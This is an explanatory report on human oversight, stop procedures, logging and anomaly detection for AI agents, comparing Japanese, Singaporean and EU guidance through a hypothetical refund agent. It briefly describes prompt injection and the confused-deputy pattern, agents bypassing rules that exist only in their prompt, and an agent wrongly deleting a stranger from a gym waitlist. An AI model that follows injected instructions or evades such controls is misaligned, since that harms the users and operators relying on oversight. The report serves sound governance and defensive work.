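# Human oversight, stop procedures and anomaly detection for autonomous AI agents

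## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to oversee one?

An AI agent is an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a given goal, according to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. 松下 (Matsushita) quotes this definition in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, a 2026 overview from the Japanese foundation JIPDEC. The Singaporean regulator IMDA found no consensus on the term in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but it identified common features. Agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. Software agents that follow fixed rules are not new, but the ones now spreading run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of text.

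Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people approve, supervise or audit what an AI agent does, so that someone remains accountable for it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines it similarly in its *Key terms*. An agent is useful because it works without someone attending to every step, but nearly every control requires some of that attention again.

Large companies are expanding their use of agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40 percent of respondents from companies with revenues above 1 billion dollars said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Much of the work agents do is still programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that software engineering made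 up nearly half of the agent activity it sampled from customers of its Claude models, while customer service and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

### The agent loop

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot takes a question and returns an answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

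The loop begins when a person or another program gives the model a goal, usually in ordinary language and with standing instructions about the job. The model then makes a plan, which is a provisional list of steps. To carry out a step, it makes a tool call. Because a language model produces text, the call is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool ("look up order") and gives the details (the order number). Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then uses the result to choose its next step, which may be to follow the plan, change it, ask a person or stop.

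The model proposes the tool call, but other software executes it. This matters for oversight because a check placed between the two steps works whether or not the model has followed its instructions.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent doesn't know the limit, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. No programmer specified that step in advance. An earlier Anthropic engineering guide, *Building effective agents* (December 2024), distinguishes agents, which choose their own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in code and the model only fills in the steps. A reviewer can trace a workflow's possible routes by reading its code, but can't do the same for an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic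 AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that prompts that look identical can lead to different actions. Testing before launch therefore cannot establish what an agent will do, and a large part of oversight has to happen while it runs or afterwards.

Errors also accumulate over the loop. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The task then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten steps and a 1 percent error rate per step, it fails nearly 10 percent of the time.

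Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach). Policy debate tends to centre on the model, but a company that buys its model from someone else can more easily change the other three parts.

### Credentials and permissions

When an agent calls a payment system, that system must check who is calling and what the caller may do. A credential, typically a secret key or token, proves the caller's identity. Permissions, also called privileges, determine what the caller may do. The two basic kinds are read access, which lets an agent retrieve data, and write access, which lets it change data. The rule of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task needs. One way to apply this rule is an allowlist, a list of the only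 tools or systems the agent may use.

The rule is old in computer security, but agents make it more urgent because they act on what they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent has to process, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them. For example, an online shop's customers can't access its payment account, but its refund agent can, and that agent reads whatever customers write. Security specialists call this pattern, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted program that has many, the "confused deputy".

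It also matters when an organisation checks an agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of its components keeps using the access approved at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The directorate recommends verifying permission at every call and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends.

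### Actions that people can and cannot undo

A chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until someone acts on it, so the person who reads it is a check, even if nobody planned it that way. An agent can take external actions, which are steps that change a system outside the agent, such as making a payment, sending an email or writing to a database. These actions can take effect before anyone sees them. Looking up an order is not an external action because it changes nothing.

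How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Rollback, which means returning a system to its state before the agent acted, works well for a database with good backups but not for an email the customer has already opened. Many actions fall between these two. For example, a shop can ask for a mistaken refund back but may need the customer's cooperation to get it.

Reversibility also depends on who holds which permissions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. That customer would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Whoever runs the gym's database could presumably restore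 the entry easily.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of 998,481 tool calls as irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer. But Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and the sample leans toward programming, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly and a developer can usually restore the old version. A refund agent ends almost every successful case with a payment and an email, so the general figure is a poor guide to its risks.

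### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, each covered action waits until a person decides on it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent, and its actions go ahead unless that person steps in. The Digital Transformation Agency also recognises a human out of the loop, where the system decides and acts without any human interaction.

Oversight of a single agent can combine these arrangements. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every step to a person only observing the agent, whose actions auditors may check later. At one intermediate level, the agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a preset limit. A person is therefore in the loop for large payments and, at most, on the loop for small ones.

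Loose use of the terms can make oversight look stricter than it is. Anthropic reports that 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a weaker standard than a human decision before each action. Its data on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, show that as people gain experience, they shift from approving actions beforehand to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time; by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Over roughly the same progression, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with no loss of attention. That may well be right, but the figures don't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users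 caught.

### One refund from start to finish

In December 2023, OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues brought most of these ideas together in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They proposed seven practices: evaluate whether the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious defaults, make its activity legible to the user, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to an accountable party, and keep it interruptible. They were largely anticipating more capable agents, since they judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They left out how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, which the Australian-led guidance of 2026 treats at length. They also divided responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user. Japan's guidelines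 similarly divide it among the AI developer, the AI provider (who supplies AI as a system or service) and the AI business user.

A hypothetical online shop, in Japanese terms an AI business user, runs a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a day. The average refund is 50 dollars, and 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong. The 10 wrong decisions a day cost the shop 500 dollars if all are overpayments of average size. Spending one minute checking each request would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, to save those 500 dollars. This illustrates IMDA's remark that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. But about seven requests arrive every minute, so a fault that made the agent approve every request would let through more than 400 in an hour, worth about 20,000 dollars.

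A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her 50 dollars back. The agent's permissions were set before she wrote. Its allowlist contains five tools, which let it look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, update the order record and send an email. Its payment credential covers only refunds to the card that paid for the order, up to the price of the order. If a message told the agent to send 5,000 dollars to another account, the payment would fail even if the model tried to make it.

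The agent looks up the order, finds that the lamp arrived four days ago, reads the policy and calls the refund tool. This call has an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait until a person permits the action. Which refunds have to wait depends on an escalation threshold, the amount, risk score or condition above which an action or alert goes to a person. If the shop sets the threshold at 200 dollars, the lamp refund goes through without approval, but a refund for a 900-dollar camera has to wait. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators should set this rule and never leave it to the agent. This seems sound, since an agent that has misjudged a case may also misjudge whether the case needs a second look. The gate also depends on the person reviewing each request carefully, and Shavit and colleagues feared that people would approve requests without really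 checking them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too much and check it too little.

While the agent works, anomaly detection automatically compares its behaviour with rules or with its normal pattern and raises alerts. Unlike the lamp refund, which looks ordinary, forty refunds to one card within an hour would trigger an alert to the person on the loop, who can start the stop procedure. The stop procedure consists of the prepared steps, people and tools for halting the agent and dealing with what it leaves unfinished. It includes the kill switch, the technical means of halting the agent at once, which in this shop might withdraw the payment credential.

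The hard part of stopping an agent is dealing with its unfinished work. If the agent halts after paying the customer for the lamp but before updating the order record, the claim will still appear open and somebody may pay her again. Shavit and colleagues discuss an agent that stops after sending two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells those two people the meeting may not take place.

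The audit log remains after the refund. It is a protected record of what the agent received, what it did and what its permissions allowed. "Protected" means above all that the agent cannot alter the log, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. People then use the log for sampling review, in which they check a selection of the agent's completed actions. Shavit and colleagues wrote that actions people can check only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The lamp refund meets that condition poorly. Nobody checked it beforehand because it fell below the threshold, and if it was a mistake, the shop can correct its own records but may have to ask the customer for the money. By setting the threshold at 200 dollars, the shop has in effect decided that it can afford individual losses below that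 amount, but not many at once.

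## What do Japan's AI business guidelines ask for?

The AI Guidelines for Business are the Japanese government's general guidance for companies that build, supply or use AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, the first version to define AI agents. The guidelines are soft law, meaning official guidance without legal force or penalties. *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries' English summary, describes them as support for voluntary efforts. The guidelines recommend a risk-based approach, in which a company matches the effort it puts into a safeguard to the severity and probability of the harm.

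The main part sets out aims and ten common principles, including safety, fairness, security, transparency and accountability. An appendix describes how a company might put them into practice. The main part also defines an agent, but nearly all the advice on controlling one is in the appendix.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, the law behind the guidelines, came fully into force on 1 September 2025 and requires very little of companies. One Asia Lawyers Group, a law firm, noted in an August 2026 newsletter that only one of the Act's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and that the Act contains no penalties. The firm still thinks companies would be wrong to conclude that they need do nothing, because in practice official guidelines cover what the Act leaves out. The system may also change, since a new AI plan approved by the cabinet in July 2026 commits the government to keep reviewing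 it, including the Act itself.

### Who is responsible for which control

The ministries divide most of their advice among AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. A provider, in their terms, builds AI into an application, product or business process before supplying it to others. The ministries give no tasks to ordinary customers, whom they call "non-business users".

One company can hold several roles. In an example from the appendix, company X runs a service for building agents, using company Y's model. Company Q uses the service to build a specialised agent, which it offers to its own clients. Q is both a business user of X's service and the provider of its own agent, so Q is responsible for maintaining that agent. In another example, an airline develops an agent that suggests destinations, finds seats and confirms bookings. The airline is both developer and provider, and the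 traveller is a non-business user.

The online shop with the refund agent therefore has to work out its role. If it buys the agent as a finished service, it is a business user and the provider operates the system. If the provider hands over the system itself, the ministries treat the system as the shop's asset and its operation as the shop's responsibility. If the shop builds the agent, it should also read the advice for providers, which contains the limits on tools and permissions.

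### Why the ministries added agents

Agents were the first topic listed in an issues paper of 2 December 2025, which sorted the comments that the ministries' experts had sent in that October. The ministries' slides of 12 March 2026 on the draft update give the reasons: agents and "physical AI" (AI that acts on the physical world, for example through a robot) were spreading, more of their risks were turning into actual cases, and committee members wanted the guidelines to name concrete risks and countermeasures for each role.

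The ministries chose a broad definition of an AI agent. It requires autonomous action toward a goal but doesn't refer to language models or external actions, or distinguish degrees of autonomy. An agent that can only search a company's manuals meets it as fully as one that pays out refunds, so how strict a company's controls should be depends on the risk rather than on the definition.

"Agentic AI" got less attention. The December paper used the term for arrangements of several agents, but by March the ministries had decided to keep it to footnotes for the year and work on a definition later. In one footnote, they warn that AI systems that connect to one another over the internet could become uncontrollable. In another, they concede that as agents grow more autonomous, human monitoring alone may well fail to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and they propose studying ways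 for AI systems to monitor each other. Yet much of the advice in the body of the appendix depends on people watching and deciding.

The body of the appendix describes more familiar dangers, such as an agent ordering goods or deleting files when nobody intended it to. An agent also takes in material from many sources and connects to many outside systems, which gives attackers more ways to reach it. A successful attack could make it send internal data out of the company. Its complicated structure can also make faults harder to find and repair.

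### When a person should decide

According to the ministries' March slides, a provider should build in a way for people to exercise judgment, because agents act autonomously. Business users are advised to use that mechanism "as appropriate" when an output could have a serious effect or cause serious harm.

They don't define "serious". They do list considerations for deciding whether a person needs to judge:

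- the rights and interests of the people affected, and what those people want
- how reliable the AI's output is, compared with human judgment
- how much time there is for a person to decide
- how capable the person deciding can be expected to be
- how much protection the matter needs, for example whether people are handling individual applications or an AI system is handling them in bulk
- how uncertain the statistical predictions are
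- how far the decision needs convincing reasons
- how likely discrimination is, for example because of social bias in the training data

The list appears under the fairness principle, so it seems meant more for decisions about people than for agents that carry out transactions. It works tolerably well for refunds. Paying 50 dollars for a broken lamp has little effect on anyone's rights. The agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer clicking through thousands of cases may do no better. Both are reasons to let the payment through.

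The same list applies differently when the agent refuses a refund. The customer loses money she may be owed, and she'll want a reason. The shop's 200-dollar threshold covers only refunds the agent is about to pay, so staff see a wrongly refused claim only if the customer complains. The shop could use the ministries' considerations to justify a second rule, such as sending disputed refusals to staff. But the ministries don't say how much weight to give each consideration, so two careful shops could reach different answers.

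Human review is of little use if the reviewer can't judge properly. The ministries advise companies to decide in advance what reviewers have to judge, and to make sure reviewers have the necessary knowledge and skill. In the section on risks, they also warn of automation bias, even when a person formally makes the final decision.

The ministries also give advice on systems designed to hand over to a person when a certain condition, similar to an escalation threshold, is met. They expect those involved to know beforehand who is responsible before, during and after the handover, and expect the provider to explain the condition and the method. They leave the choice of condition to the company. The advice is worded for AI that works through "actuators", but the appendix extends that term to devices that output text, so it plausibly covers a refund agent that passes a 900-dollar claim to an employee.

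### The reasons a language model gives

A reviewer checking the camera refund will probably first read the agent's explanation, which might be that the customer reported a cracked lens within the return period. The ministries' slides describe a new warning to developers that the grounds a large language model gives for a decision are plausible reasons and do not explain the internal logic behind it.

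The warning is hard to reconcile with the ministries' advice on human judgment, which assumes that the reviewer has an explanation from an AI that can explain itself. If the refund agent runs on a language model, the reviewer may have only a well-written justification, which could make automation bias worse. The sensible response is to show the reviewer the evidence as well (the order record, the delivery date and the customer's photograph) so that she can reach her own view. A log of the agent's stated reasons has the same weakness, because those reasons may not be why the agent acted.

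### Limits on tools, permissions and data

Some controls don't depend on a person watching the agent when it acts. According to the slides, providers should restrict which tools and systems an agent connects to, because agents connect to more outside systems than earlier AI did. An allowlist is the natural way to do this. Providers should also set permissions so that the agent can't carry out unintended operations, and the ministries' summary of the update explicitly includes least privilege.

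The ministries want all three roles to keep data to a minimum, so that less can leak if an attack succeeds. They also recommend that developers check that a model is genuine, in case someone has maliciously altered it, and that providers check whether the publishers of any open-source software they use are reliable.

This division of work suits a large provider with a security team. It works less well for a shop that buys a refund agent, because the provider sets the agent's permissions but the shop loses money if the agent misuses them. The guidelines expect business users to learn the system's purpose and risks from the provider. A shop would benefit from asking specifically whether the agent's payment credential works for anything besides refunds to the original card.

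### Stopping the agent and planning for incidents

The term "kill switch" appears twice in the appendix's advice to business users, once for security breaches and once for harm to people or property. Both times it is one of several first responses. The company can roll back the AI system or switch to a substitute, stop the system with the kill switch, disconnect it from the network, find out what happened, and report to those affected. The ministries also suggest insurance to help with compensation, and an independent body to investigate the cause.

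The lists set no order or time limit. They also include rolling back the AI system. This would restore an earlier version of the refund agent but would not recover money the agent had already sent, so the shop needs its own plan for half-finished refunds.

The guidelines are more detailed on organisational preparation. Incident goal 3-4-2 in Appendix 2 asks companies to plan their response to an AI incident in advance and to rehearse it. The preparations include naming a contact point and a responsible executive, dividing duties, and setting up lines of communication with lawyers and other outside experts. If an incident could seriously disrupt the business, the company should consider including it in its business continuity plan. One fictional company in the appendix does this because its operations depend on an AI system that it may have to switch off. It practises the plan at least once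 a year.

A rehearsal would answer questions for the shop that the lists of first responses leave open. For example, an employee who sees forty refunds go to one card needs to know whether she may withdraw the agent's payment credential herself or must first reach a manager, who may be asleep while the agent keeps paying.

### Logs and regular checks

The guidelines ask business users to arrange how they will manage logs, such as records of operations, inputs and outputs, before they start using an AI system. Once it is running, they should check the logs regularly for abnormal operations and have a way to report them immediately. The March slides link the regular checks of operation history to the autonomy of agents and physical AI.

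A company still has to turn this into a log policy, and several questions follow from the ministries' advice.

In a hypothetical example under goal 4-2, a company runs an AI service whose code none of its employees can interpret. The company asks the developer to automatically log the inputs and outputs that strongly affect performance, and to teach its staff how to monitor them. That log would be too narrow for an agent. A refund agent's log, for example, would also need to include tool calls and the permissions in force.

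The main part of the guidelines calls for companies to keep relevant documents for a set period, in a form people can find and use. But the advice to business users includes deleting unneeded data and redundant logs. Keeping everything forever creates a privacy risk, since a customer's message about a broken lamp may contain her address. The shop has to choose a retention period long enough for disputes to surface.

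The ministries note in the appendix's notes on contracts that, after an accident, every party in the supply chain may have to explain its part and produce objective evidence. Logs can supply that evidence, but disclosing them may weaken security or reveal commercial information. Agreeing in the contract on who may see the logs is easier than settling it after an accident.

Checking "regularly" could mean every morning or every quarter. A quarterly review might reveal a slow drift in the shop agent's decisions, but it would come far too late to limit the loss from a fault that made the agent approve every request.

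### Is human confirmation required in practice?

The guidelines do not effectively require human confirmation, though legal commentary can suggest that they do. Oh-Ebashi (2026), a Japanese law firm, writes in its newsletter that companies using agents "must also pay careful attention to the risks identified" in the guidelines and take suitable measures. Human approval is one such measure, but so are spending caps and narrow permissions.

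The wording of the appendix doesn't support the stronger reading. Its introduction says companies need not carry out everything in it as written. The part for business users presents its methods as examples only, to be chosen based on risk, technology and resources. The ministries' examples of agents also include no approval step. The airline's agent can go from checking seats to confirming the booking in one sequence, and an agent for sales and customer support answers enquiries around the clock and sends personalised emails.

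The ministries do, however, expect business users to involve human judgment in deciding whether and how to use an AI's decision, so that results are fair. A company can arguably do this when it designs its refund policy, without reviewing every refund. The ministries are firmer when a company uses AI output to help evaluate a particular person. The company should then tell that person, rely on reasonable human judgment while guarding against automation bias, and explain itself on request. If the refund agent began to mark customers as probable fraudsters, the shop would have a much weaker case for leaving the decision to the agent.

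The guidelines call for some arrangement that lets people decide serious cases, without requiring a person to confirm each external action. A shop that ran a refund agent without such an arrangement would have trouble defending the choice, though the guidelines contain no enforceable rules.

The ministries also expect a company to publish a policy on its use of AI when the AI's output directly affects customers or other outsiders. The policy should cover the scope of use, the risks and a contact point. The ministries relax this expectation when the AI only prepares a draft and the company ensures that a person really makes the final decision. The expectation would apply to automatic lamp refunds. It might not apply to the camera refund, but only if the employee really decides and doesn't simply click "approve".

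Under the main part of the guidelines, business users should follow the provider's terms of service, according to the ministries' Japanese summary, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026). If those terms require an employee to confirm every refund above a certain amount, the shop is contractually bound to do so, even if the appendix leaves this step optional.

The shop won't find its 200-dollar threshold in the guidelines. The agent risks in Appendix 1, incident goal 3-4-2 and all of Appendix 5, the part for business users, contain no numerical threshold for escalation, whether an amount, a risk score or a number of actions per hour. They don't mention sampling review either. Regular log review is close, but it comes with no rule for which completed actions to check or how many. Appendix 2 describes an invented company whose internal auditors concentrate on high-risk areas, but they are choosing which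 parts of the business to audit. A shop would still have to decide how many of yesterday's 10,000 refund decisions to recheck.

Leaving out numbers is defensible, because a $200 loss might be trivial to an airline and serious to a small shop. But it also lets a company truthfully report that it follows the guidelines while setting its threshold so high that almost nothing reaches a person.

### Other Japanese guidance

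A company may need other official documents besides Version 1.2, such as the communications ministry's guideline on technical measures for AI security, also from March 2026. The ministries added references to that guideline in the main part's security principle and in the appendix's advice to developers and providers. A business user that reads only its own part of the appendix could miss the security guideline.

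The appendix recommends version 1.10 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems to developers and providers. The institute replaced that version with *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）* on 7 July 2026, just over three months after the guidelines came out. In January 2026 the institute also issued an "approach book" on responding to AI incidents, which is relevant to goal 3-4-2.

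The government has separate rules for its own purchases and use of generative AI, which don't apply to the shop. It approved a revised version on 12 June 2026 that covers high-risk uses and the role of Chief AI Officers, as Digital Watch reported in *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026).

Civil liability is separate from compliance with the guidelines. METI's handbook on civil liability distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on in a person's place. The refund agent can be both, since it assists the employee who examines the camera claim but issues the lamp refund in the employee's place. Changing the shop's threshold moves cases between these categories, which the shop should know before raising it to save staff time.

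### The burden on small firms

The ministries' committees disagreed more about how much to ask companies to read than about whether to cover agents. Members wanted concrete risks and countermeasures, which make the guidelines longer. The March slides also record the concern that, as the guidelines grow, they must still suit local governments and small businesses that are only beginning to organise their use of AI. This concern is reasonable, because the edition of the appendix that shows the changes is 196 pages long, and the checklists and case studies are in separate files.

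In response, the ministries kept the guidelines' text and prepared two aids for using it. METI prepared a beginners' guide that explains what to do first and how to consult the guidelines. The communications ministry prepared a rule-based chatbot that directs users to the passages relevant to their role. The ministries planned to release both by the end of March 2026 and revise them later.

The guidelines also let companies limit the measures they adopt. The English summary of the appendix, *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), says companies can pick only the worksheet items they need. The appendix warns that excessive safeguards raise costs and can cancel out the benefits of AI, and that refusing to use AI until the risk is zero is itself a risk. One fictional company in the appendix keeps its checklist short because people stop taking an overlong one seriously.

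Shorter documents don't help small companies find independent reviewers. In another invented example, a small AI developer has no internal audit department, so developers who don't work directly on its AI management system help check it. Because colleagues tend to be lenient with one another, the company has the results go to an auditor who reports directly to the executive in charge. A shop with six employees may not have enough people to do even this. If the person who set up the refund agent also reviews its logs and controls the kill switch, nobody independent is checking her work.

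## What do other governments require?

Singapore, Spain and the United States have addressed AI agents by name, but without creating new legal duties. The binding laws in the European Union and South Korea apply to AI in general, and most of the duties they impose cover only uses that legislators consider especially risky. The most practical advice for a company that runs an agent is therefore in non-binding documents.

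### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's IMDA launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026. The law firm CMS called it the first in the world and a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework is not binding and is written for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

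The advice on approval is more specific than Japan's. IMDA suggests four kinds of action that should wait for a person:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- atypical actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- actions on which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

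Because payments are on the list, a literal reading would require approval for every refund the shop's agent issues. IMDA probably doesn't intend that, since it also accepts requiring approval only for large payments, and it warns that continuous oversight of agents leads to alert fatigue and automation bias. The shop can therefore defend its 200-dollar threshold, provided it has worked out what the smaller refunds could cost.

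IMDA also says an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without overwhelming the reviewer with raw logs. For a high-risk action, the company can require the reviewer to write down a reason before approving or rejecting it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

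Version 1.5 added ways to check the reviewers. A company can track how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. IMDA notes that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also occur because an accurate agent gives reviewers little to reject. If errors are as rare among the shop's large refunds as among all its decisions, 1 in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing 3,000 requests without an error to reject (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). The shop would therefore need thousands of decisions before an unbroken run of approvals was strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Response times are more useful, because a reviewer who approves a refund in two seconds can't have examined the photograph and delivery record.

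IMDA wants companies to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, whereas a serious one might pause the agent until a person has looked at it. A catastrophic malfunction may call for terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the approver is unreachable or when no approval policy covers the action. If the shop's only reviewer is asleep, the 900-dollar camera refund is held, which protects the shop's money but makes the customer wait.

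The monitoring advice combines fixed rules, such as an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a set time, with statistical detection of unusual behaviour and agents that watch other agents. Companies should prioritise high-risk activities such as financial transactions and database updates, and make sure nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. IMDA sets no retention period.

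It also recommends regular audits, without saying how many actions to check. One of its case studies describes how Dayos, a business software company, combines audits with approval for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent closes 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

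This is a sensible design, though IMDA's account includes no error rates from before or after its adoption. Dayos lets its agent act alone only where every action is fully reversible. The refund agent doesn't meet that condition, because the shop can't reliably take back a 50-dollar payment.

Another case study is more relevant to the shop. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that includes a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything the authorisation does not allow. If a fault made the shop's agent approve every refund, a similar ceiling on each day's total refunds would limit the damage, but a threshold for individual refunds would not.

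IMDA also uses refunds to show how two agents can conflict. A customer-support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks those above a certain amount. Even if both work as designed, a customer may be promised a refund and not receive it. Testing the two agents separately would probably not reveal this, so IMDA recommends testing them together too.

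### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, is binding. A "provider" under the Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional activities, much like an AI business user in Japan. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

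The duties on oversight and logging apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it is used in an area listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Refunds aren't on the list. But if the shop bought a second agent, sold for recruitment, to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and email those it rejects, that use would be high-risk.

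Article 12 requires the recruitment agent to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must do the same for logs under its own control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months isn't automatically enough. It may be too short, for example, if an applicant discovers a pattern of discrimination a year later.

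Article 14 deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026, which requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
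- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The last three words matter for agents. If someone presses the stop button after a recruitment agent has emailed rejections to half of the applicants, the agent stops, but not in a safe state. A provider that follows the wording has to plan for unfinished work as well as cut off the agent's access.

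Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. It may be enough that a manager can reverse a rejection after the applicant has been told. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

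Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says they need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

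Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, the provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must report the incident under Article 73 itself.

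A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

### When the EU duties start

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. They left Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged, so the delay doesn't weaken companies' eventual duties.

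A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, so how many older agents remain exempt could depend on whether authorities treat that as a significant design change.

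The starting date of Article 73 is less clear. In the consolidated text of Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the exceptions don't include the chapter that contains Article 73. But Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. This suggests that providers will have little to report under Article 73 before then.

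The refund agent's provider must already make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The shop must also take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", their ability to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The Omnibus softened this second duty, which previously required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Neither duty gives anyone at the shop the means to stop the agent.

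### Why a general-purpose agent may fall outside

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which the provider states. This works well for a recruitment agent but badly for an agent sold for general office work, which might arrange meetings one day and rank job applicants the next without any change to its software.

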